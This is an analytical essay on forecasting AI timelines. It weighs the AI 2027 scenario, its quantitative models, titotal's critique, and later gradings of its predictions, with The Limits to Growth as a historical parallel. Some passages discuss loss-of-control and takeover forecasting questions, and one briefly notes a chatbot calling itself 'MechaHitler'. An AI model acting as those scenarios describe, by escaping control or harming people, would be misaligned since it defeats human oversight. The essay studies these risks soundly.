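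The essay is less clear about what would count against *AI 2027*. By November 2025, its writers had moved their medians for strong AGI later, from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland and from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen. They attributed this to events since April and to improvements in their model, so near-term evidence evidently affects their forecasts. But they named no observation in the next few years that would make them give up the idea of an intelligence explosion. A decade without strong AGI would count heavily against their view, but governments can't wait that long to decide what to do.

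The normal-technology camp has a similar problem with its second condition, because people may disagree about when self-improvement has happened. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published on the camp's website, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. It also denies that anything a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the other camp's AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. If a lab automates its research and little changes outside for two years, one camp could cite the lab as evidence for its view and the other could cite the economy. The camps would need to forecast research automation and its economic effects separately.

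Both camps said they were working on measures that would distinguish their futures in advance.

### Why The Limits to Growth fitted the data and settled little

Readers of long-range scenarios faced the same difficulty half a century earlier. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, food, industrial output, natural resources and pollution into the twenty-first century. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, commissioned the book. The book's 12 scenarios used different assumptions about technology, resources and society's priorities. Some ended in *collapse*, a steep fall in living standards and population.

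Critics dismissed the book when no collapse came. Some claimed it had predicted that resources would run out by 1990, although the downturns in all its graphs come after 2000. An uneventful 1990 was equally likely in the scenarios that ended in collapse and the one that avoided it, so it was not evidence for either outcome (the likelihood ratio was 1).

Matching the data was not much more informative. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 edition with data available in 2019 on ten of the model's variables, and counted how often each scenario was the closest fit. To qualify, a scenario had to be within 20% of the observed level and within 50% of the observed rate of change, and its typical error over the whole period, usually from 1990, had to stay below 20%.

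| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | The same doubled resources, with exceptionally fast technological progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, with a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

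The counts add up to 20 for only ten variables because Herrington counted every scenario that tied. On two variables, no scenario met her standard, so the other eight averaged 2.5 "closest" scenarios each, out of four. The two leading scenarios differ on the main question, since one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Herrington could not tell them apart because they hardly diverge before 2020, as she explained in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021).

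The count of close fits depended on small differences. For human welfare, all four scenarios were within 4% of the observed level, but only comprehensive technology counted as a close fit, because its rate of change was off by 40%, while the next best scenario's was off by 62%. Herrington warned that a few more years of data could change the result.

She credited the close fit of all four scenarios to the model's accuracy. The fit is some evidence that World3 described the recent past well, but its makers had recalibrated it using two decades of data after 1972, so the comparison was not a clean test of the original forecast. And because all four scenarios fitted closely, the comparison can't show which ending is coming. Graham Turner had found as late as 2014 that the original business-as-usual scenario fitted best, but he used the 1972 version of the model, in which the scenarios separate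 sooner.

Herrington's firmer conclusion was that growth would stop within a decade or so, because both leading scenarios show this. But none of her four scenarios has industrial output growing indefinitely, so continued growth could not have been the best fit. The economist Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity would raise the prices of resources and push people towards substitutes. To test his view against World3, someone would need curves showing what would happen if he were right, and a year by which they would differ measurably from the model's.

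*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) changed the model's inputs to match newer data. The peaks of most variables became higher and moved a few years later, but the simulation still ended in collapse. The correction may be right, but it means that a collapse arriving a few years late would not refute the model, so its defenders would have to say how long a delay would refute it.

### Conditional trees

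Forecasters can look deliberately for early questions on which a long-range forecast depends, instead of waiting for two curves to separate by chance. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this between 2022 and 2023. The long-range question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

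The team interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In interviews of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for an event that would change that probability a lot and that the person thought at least 10% likely to happen by an early date. The person gave a new probability assuming the event happened, then repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a *conditional tree*, a chain of possible events with a revised forecast at each step. The team used the interviews to write 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria.

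Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about extinction if it did or did not happen. This gives the question's *value of information*, which measures how far its answer is expected to move a forecast:

value = P(yes) × shift if yes + P(no) × shift if no

Here "shift" is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the forecast moves from q to p, the shift is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). An event that almost certainly won't happen gets a low value, even if it would change the forecast a lot. A likely event that wouldn't change the forecast also gets a low value.

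A forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divided a question's value by the most that any answer could be worth to that forecaster. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. For example, suppose the long-range question is whether the explosive view is right. Of the two milestones at the start of this section, the one with chances of 90% and 80% removes about 1% of the reader's uncertainty on average, and the one with 50% and 5% removes about 21%.

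The highest-scoring real question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, well below 21%. The second-highest, at 3.6%, was about loss of control by 2030. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. A question about AI companies' revenue was also in the top five, at 1.7%.

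For comparison, the team took ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative, on whether OpenAI would solve alignment for superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The platforms had not chosen their questions for this purpose, and popular questions are often interesting in their own right. A larger share of the platform questions were also about how fast AI would advance, and a smaller share were about the harm it might do.

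The scores depend heavily on who is answering, and these come from eight fairly sceptical people who made quick judgments about remote events. The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while the experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether AI was aligned. A question can also be informative to two people without bringing them closer to agreement. If an AI disaster would move one person from 20% to 40% and another from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would widen their disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues therefore proposed a separate measure, the *value of discrimination*, which is how much a question is expected to narrow a disagreement.

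*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project in which 22 people worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Raising a sceptic's estimate to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Two independent observations with a ratio of 10 each would raise that estimate only to about 11%. One or two milestones by 2030 are therefore unlikely to end the disagreement, even if both sides accept the results.

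Forecasters can also borrow the structure of an opponent's model and put their own probabilities into it, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends. Someone who expects gradual progress could do this with *AI 2027* by assigning one probability to the arrival of a superhuman coder and another to rapid improvement once it exists. If they give the coder 40% and the rapid improvement 2%, the coder's arrival should not trouble them much, because the test of their view is whether rapid improvement follows in the months afterwards.

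The institute has since put its extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The first of the 75 questions resolve in 2030, so no one can check before then whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

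## The models behind the dates in AI 2027

A story can put the first superhuman coder in March 2027 without explaining why the date isn't 2032. A quantitative model calculates the date from inputs, such as how good AI is now and how fast it is improving, so someone who disagrees can change an input and see how far the date moves. But the date is only as reliable as the inputs, and a graph of simulation results can look like measured data even when it is based on a few guesses.

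*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, presents a model of this kind. The model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. An AI system qualifies if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to be good at deciding which experiments to run. The model leaves out catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and serious supply problems, most of which would make the date later.

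### Extending METR's trend

Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the date in two ways. The simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. In March 2025, the best public model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of full-time work, while Lifland thought ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

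If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, it grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. METR's data gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 but three and a half months from 2024 onwards, so Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half takes ten doublings, or 45 months, which would end in December 2028.

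They also considered *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings is then:

t = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The part in brackets is always less than 1, so the total never reaches T/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore passes every level, however high, before December 2028. As a function of time, it is:

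H(t) = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^(ln 2 / ln 0.9)

The exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon goes to infinity as the bracket approaches zero.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Time needed at a constant 4.5 months each | Time needed if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 256 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | About 130 years of work | 90 months | 40 months |
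| 40 | About 140 million years of work | 180 months | 44 months |

Lifland gave a 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to shrinking ones and 10% to lengthening ones. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their public ones.

The model also speeds up every curve to account for AI's help with AI research. It treats better algorithms as half of AI progress and more computing power as the other half. AI tools speed up the algorithmic half by around 10% at the start, and by 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists, in Lifland's median estimate. Even the "exponential" curve therefore grows faster than exponentially.

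Most of the inputs are ranges. The simulation picks a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach a superhuman coder in a given year is the model's probability for that year. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027, and 80% of the runs gave dates between October 2025 and 2039.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more trust in the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, then estimates how much more progress AI would need before it could do an engineer's real job. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same method with their own estimates. The table gives the median number of months for each gap, at the 2024 pace of progress.

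| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large programs | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no automatic tests of its work | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed at a low enough cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

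The simulation shortens these times as AI begins to help with research. Lifland's median was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* calls the method "clever" and endorses it, so the gap of more than three years comes mostly from the inputs, which the table compares. Compared with Lifland, FutureSearch expected AI to have much more difficulty working without automatic tests, and it allowed almost three times as long for unforeseen problems.

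The last row, Lifland's 5.5 months for unknown gaps, may matter most. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that this way of forecasting AI has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply there argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepts the warning, since people once thought an AI would need general intelligence to master chess. Lifland's 5.5 months is a guess about how often people will discover new gaps again.

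### What titotal found

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast, mainly of its superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because a two-month task takes the same planning skills as a one-month task. They also pointed to the faster trend since 2024. Titotal answered that long tasks might be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer worked examples of them, and that the recent speed-up could be a one-off gain from new training methods.

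Even a good argument for accelerating growth would not establish this curve. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

When companies start releasing models sooner after training them, release dates make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company finished training one model in January 2023 and released it seven months later, then finished another in January 2025 and released it after one month. The releases are 18 months apart, but the improvement took 24 months. The forecast included the opposite argument, that because companies now release models sooner, progress must be accelerating even more than the release dates suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted the criticism and withdrew the argument.

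Titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. A bug that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 helps to explain this. They had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow exponentially, but the code made the *total* speed grow that way. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the superhuman coder, the multiplier halfway there should be:

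1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^½ ≈ 1.87

The code gave 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^½, or about 3.06. The intended formula never falls below 1 at any past date, so it could not have made research in 2022 so slow. The bug moved the model's median by about nine months.

The most likely date also depended surprisingly little on how good AI was at the start. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the curve with shrinking doubling times, they delay reaching Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months. Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much lower horizon should also give less weight to that curve, since the arguments for it are stronger for long tasks. That is reasonable,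 but users have to make this adjustment by hand.

Some inputs had no range, including the starting horizon of 15 minutes and the 10% by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The 10% matters far more than the starting horizon. If each doubling time were 5% shorter instead, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months rather than 45, in September 2032 rather than December 2028. Lifland added a range for this input in an update dated May 2025, which went online in June. The range moved his median by only about a month, presumably because it allowed for faster shrinking as well as slower.

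Titotal's other complaint was that the graphs made the forecast look more empirical than it was. The write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and concludes that AI will match the best humans in 2026. But the simulation uses a range of dates that each forecaster chose, not that curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal also objected that the write-up assumes the curve's upper limit of about 2.0, when the data alone suggested that scores had nearly stopped rising. Kokotajlo and Lifland were right on this second point, because a limit of about 0.5, as in titotal's fit, makes no sense when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. They agreed that they should have explained how much judgment went into the dates.

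### Whether a weak model is better than none

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited this to say it plausibly would. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In Lifland's updated model, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year was more than 10%, even when the doubling time was not assumed to shrink.

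They also called the model the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see their reasoning and build something better. Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people basing life decisions on them, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Defenders of the forecast answered that such plans may not exist, and that people who ignore every model still act on a forecast, usually the unstated one that little will change.

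The bug supports both the case for publishing rough models and the case against it. Titotal could run the model backwards only because the team had published its code, and a forecast based only on intuition can't be checked this way. But the error was in the code when the forecast first reached a large audience, many of whom probably took the graphs as evidence. Readers can learn from a rough model by changing its inputs, but it can mislead them if they only read off the date. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful when the forecast came out in April.

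### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single model in three stages. AI first automates coding. It then automates *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The model still uses METR's time horizon, but the horizon's growth now depends on *effective compute* instead of directly on the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If investment slows and companies buy fewer chips, the horizon grows more slowly.

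The old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, with every input at Lifland's median and a shrinking doubling time. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
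| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from correcting the old model. For example, it had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Only about seven months of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

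The range of dates a simulation produces can be too narrow. The 2025 model included uncertainty about its inputs but not about whether its equations were right, and changing the equations moved the date by years. In April 2025, Lifland set his overall median for a superhuman coder at 2030, more than a year later than his preferred method gave, because he suspected that the model had flaws he didn't know about.

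The new model also weakened the case for an intelligence explosion. In the old model, once AI had automated research, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching from shrinking to constant doubling times moves the predicted date of full coding automation five years later, to 2034. If he also assumes that the recent doubling time of about four months will last, the date is 2030. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he gives about a 90% probability to shrinking doubling times in the new model, up from 45% in the old one, because he thinks AI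 will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. He chose how fast they shrink by writing down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what this implied for the curve. This helps prevent him from picking a number to get a particular date, though the number is still a judgment.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that the new model has 33 inputs and that one of them, the rate at which doublings get easier or harder, could move coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. If AI does a fraction f of AI research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, then:

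speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

AI that does half the tasks doubles the output of the human researchers, and AI that does 99% multiplies it by 100. In Kwa's median simulation, AI does 99% of the tasks by 2032. That date depends mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much AI has to improve to take over more tasks.

Kwa's result suggests that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential growth in time horizon. He started from the AI Futures Project's model and took his inputs from educated guesses, other forecasters' models and conversations, so the result is not independent confirmation. He also saw little chance of testing the model on earlier years, because AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025.

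### The story came before the model

The team did not get the dates in *AI 2027* from the 2025 model, so flaws in that model do not show that the dates were wrong. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a timeline close to Kokotajlo's median at the time. Kokotajlo based that median on a sense that AI was already good at most things except long projects, and that companies had barely begun to train it for those. METR published the time-horizon trend more than a year after that draft, shortly before *AI 2027* came out.

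Lifland told AXRP that the team did its forecast of computing power early and used the numbers directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later, and the team changed little in the story to match them. These later forecasts did influence the time between milestones such as automated coding and superintelligence. Otherwise, Lifland said, they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

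The model is therefore better seen as a check on whether 2027 was plausible than as the source of the date. When the new model's forecast moved to the 2030s, the scenario lost some of its support, but Kokotajlo's original intuition didn't depend on the old equations. If a superhuman coder did arrive in March 2027, the scenario would have the date right, but that would do little to vindicate a model with a known bug.

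### Finding the input that drives the date

A reader can test any model of this kind by changing one input at a time. The table shows the results for the simplest version of the 2025 model, which leaves out AI's help with research and the adjustments for cost and internal models. The starting inputs are a 15-minute horizon, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half.

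| Change | Months until AI reaches the threshold | Main evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | |
| Start at 30 minutes | 41 | METR's tests |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 70 | METR's trend, which depends on the years included |
| Threshold of 10 years | 73 | Judgment |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | Judgment and a few recent data points |

The best-measured input, the starting horizon, hardly affects the date. The threshold has a large effect, and Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years. AI's help with research also matters, since leaving it out delayed Lifland's median in the gaps method by four years in titotal's comparison. The date is therefore much less certain than one might expect from METR's measurements.

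Inputs can also interact. Raising the threshold from a month and a half to ten years adds 28 months if doubling times are constant, but only about eight months if each one is 10% shorter than the last. Someone confident that doubling times shrink doesn't need to worry much about the threshold, so the first thing to look for is evidence of whether they do.

That evidence will be slow to arrive. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the curve with a constant doubling time reaches four hours by September 2026, and the one with a shrinking doubling time reaches about seven. METR can change its results by more than that difference by changing how it counts cheating. By March 2028, the curves are far apart, at 64 hours and about five years of work, but tasks that long are expensive to build and to time people on. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have mostly given up measuring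 horizons by 2027, which is when the two curves should be separating.

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kwa also expects rough estimates of uplift to narrow the range of dates more than time horizons do. Establishing a trend in uplift would take a good study about every six months, and nobody had established one when Kokotajlo wrote.

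## Grading AI 2027 against the calendar

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast with a method that doesn't require a trend in uplift. They check how far the world has got through the events of *AI 2027*, then adjust the remaining dates to match. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, they judged that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%. Both figures depend heavily on what they chose to count.

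### From a miss to a pace

The team expresses each result as a *pace multiplier*:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level ÷ time reality takes to reach it

Both times start in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company has annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI had about $20 billion at the end of 2025. If the scenario's revenue grows at a steady rate, it passes $20 billion about five weeks into 2026, or 10.1 months after the scenario's start. OpenAI got there in nine months, so the real pace was 10.1/9, or about 1.13, times the scenario's.

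The result for OpenAI's valuation was much lower. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. This took two to three months in the scenario and six to seven in reality, depending on the days chosen within those months, so the multiplier could be from 0.29 to 0.5. Lifland gave the team's figure as 44% in a comment on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts. Early multipliers are rough because a few weeks are a large part of such a short period.

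To turn a pace into a forecast, the team stretches the rest of the story:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

Here 2025.25 stands for the start of April 2025. In AI 2027, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, these dates move to December 2027 and June 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this with their model gave mid-2028 and mid-2030.

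### The grades for 2025

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Time horizon | A curve that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Revenue of the leading company | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Its valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
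| Computing power | Several forecasts | No training run clearly larger than that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025 | Mostly on pace |
| Uplift in AI research | Rising through 2025 | About the scenario's starting level | 0.17 (disputed) |

The best SWE-bench Verified score was 72% when the team made its forecast, and by the summer it had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted 13 points. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was much more favorable. It listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% at the end of September and called the forecast remarkably close, since the score was one month late and three points short. It also listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August, while the team used 74.5% for the same model, a difference equal to more than a third of the predicted gain. The higher scores probably come from letting a model make several attempts at each problem, and the scenario did not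 specify how many attempts to allow.

There are two results for time horizon because the team shared a graph that mistakenly showed time horizons rising faster than its model implied. Actual time horizons rose at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, which is the fairer test of what readers saw. Compared with a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the figure is 104%, which is a fairer test of the model itself.

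The team's old and new models also give very different time horizons for the end of 2026. At the scenario's speed, the old model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, while a version of the new model adjusted to the same speed gives about a year. The longer horizon is about 17 times the shorter one, a difference of about 16 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. A reader asked the AI Futures Project which of the two it was predicting. Unless the team picks one before METR's results arrive, it could count a wide range of results as on pace.

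The revenue forecast is the clearest success, partly because a critic had rejected it in advance. In April 2025, *Comments on AI 2027* called the scenario's forecast of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 implausible, because OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The 2027 forecast could still fail, but by mid-2026 revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been in February.

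Lifland said valuations had also nearly caught up by then with the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that OpenAI's official valuation was only $852 billion. Prices above $1 trillion came from secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell their stakes, and Lifland trusted those prices more than the reader did. The target for the end of 2026 is also unclear, because the team gave it as $2.5 trillion in February and Lifland later gave it as $3 trillion.

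Kokotajlo and Lifland graded most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 as on pace, but some of these were easy to get right. They admit the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. AI 2027 also said that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer happen unless a user provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team called this a potential counterexample and left it undecided, because users had provoked some of the behaviour but not all.

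The story also overstated the leading company's lead. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the team put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. This error may matter more than a test score that came later than predicted, because in the story a single committee can decide whether to keep using the most dangerous AI in the world. If three companies are within two months of one another, one company's decision to stop would achieve much less.

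### What the 17% for uplift means

Newman wrote on Second Thoughts that uplift was only 17% of what the team had predicted. He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied with different explanations. Lifland said the pace was 17% *slower* than predicted, which would make the multiplier 0.83. Kokotajlo attributed the low figure to the team's overestimate of uplift in early 2025. He said uplift had since risen about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

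A multiplier of 0.17 fits the team's other statements best. In February, the team wrote that its estimate of uplift for the end of 2025 was similar to its original estimate for the start of the scenario. So uplift took nine months to reach a level that it had at the beginning of the scenario or soon after. With a multiplier of 0.17, those nine months match about a month and a half of the scenario, whereas with 0.83 they would match seven and a half months. Lifland's "17% slower" therefore looks like a slip. Newman's wording was also wrong, because the 17% compares lengths of time, not amounts of uplift.

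An example with invented figures for reality shows how a steep rise can get such a low grade. Suppose that in the story AI makes research 10% faster in April 2025 and 50% faster in January 2026, but in reality the speed-ups on those dates are 2.6% and 13%. Both grow fivefold in nine months. But the story reaches 13% in a month and a half, while reality takes the full nine months, so the multiplier is 0.16.

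Stretching the scenario's timeline by this multiplier would give dates that are far too late. If the actual and predicted lines keep growing at the same rate, the actual one will stay about seven and a half months behind and reach the scenario's January 2027 level in August 2027. Dividing by 0.16 would put that date in the 2030s. The multiplier works when progress is slower than predicted, but not when the forecast has the right rate and the wrong starting point.

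The starting point was wrong because the team had little evidence about it. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Kokotajlo said on the AI Futures Project's blog that the team would have made a lower estimate if they had known this.

Later estimates haven't settled the size of the uplift either, so anyone grading it is comparing one guess with another. A newer METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as fast at coding. The uplift for AI research as a whole is smaller than for coding, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

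### How averaging sets the headline

The team reached its 65% by averaging the results within each category, such as compute or revenue and valuation, and then combining the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Without this grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which was mostly on pace.

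Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the lower figures because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it, and because they could measure AI's abilities directly. This is a good reason, and the choice made their own forecast look worse. But a less scrupulous forecaster could choose whichever average looked better, and the choice moves the date of full coding automation by almost a year. It would therefore be safer to fix the weights when publishing the scenario.

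| Pace | Where it comes from | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Categories, lower figure | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February's headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These dates come from the stretching formula alone, without the adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff.

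### The August regrading

In its August 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The project had not published a newer grading by late November.

The team had changed the list of predictions, so the rise from 65% does not by itself show that AI sped up. It dropped expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and the compute forecasts for late 2025, where it had mostly done well. It also left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese AI company for lack of data, and began estimating uplift separately for public and internal models. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable, but the team could have graded the old and new lists side by side, as statisticians do when they change the goods in a price index.

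The biggest error in August was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no progress. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but if the team replaces a measure only when the result is bad, its grades will be too high.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The team thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The story's six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models was about right, since one analysis put the real gap at seven months. The team also doubted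 that the leading American companies were as well protected against criminal hackers and disloyal staff as OpenBrain is at that point in the story.

The team graded China's awakening as a miss, which was stricter than its own method required. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the scenario's June 2026 events are not due until about November, so the team could have graded the awakening as late.

### How the forecasters' own dates moved

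Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. The table gives their medians for automated coding, except for Kokotajlo's first median, which is for the intelligence explosion.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About a year and a half earlier than in January |
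| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Lifland's 2030 forecast was for the superhuman coder, while his later forecasts are for the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to achieve. His forecast therefore shifted slightly more in 2025 than the table suggests.

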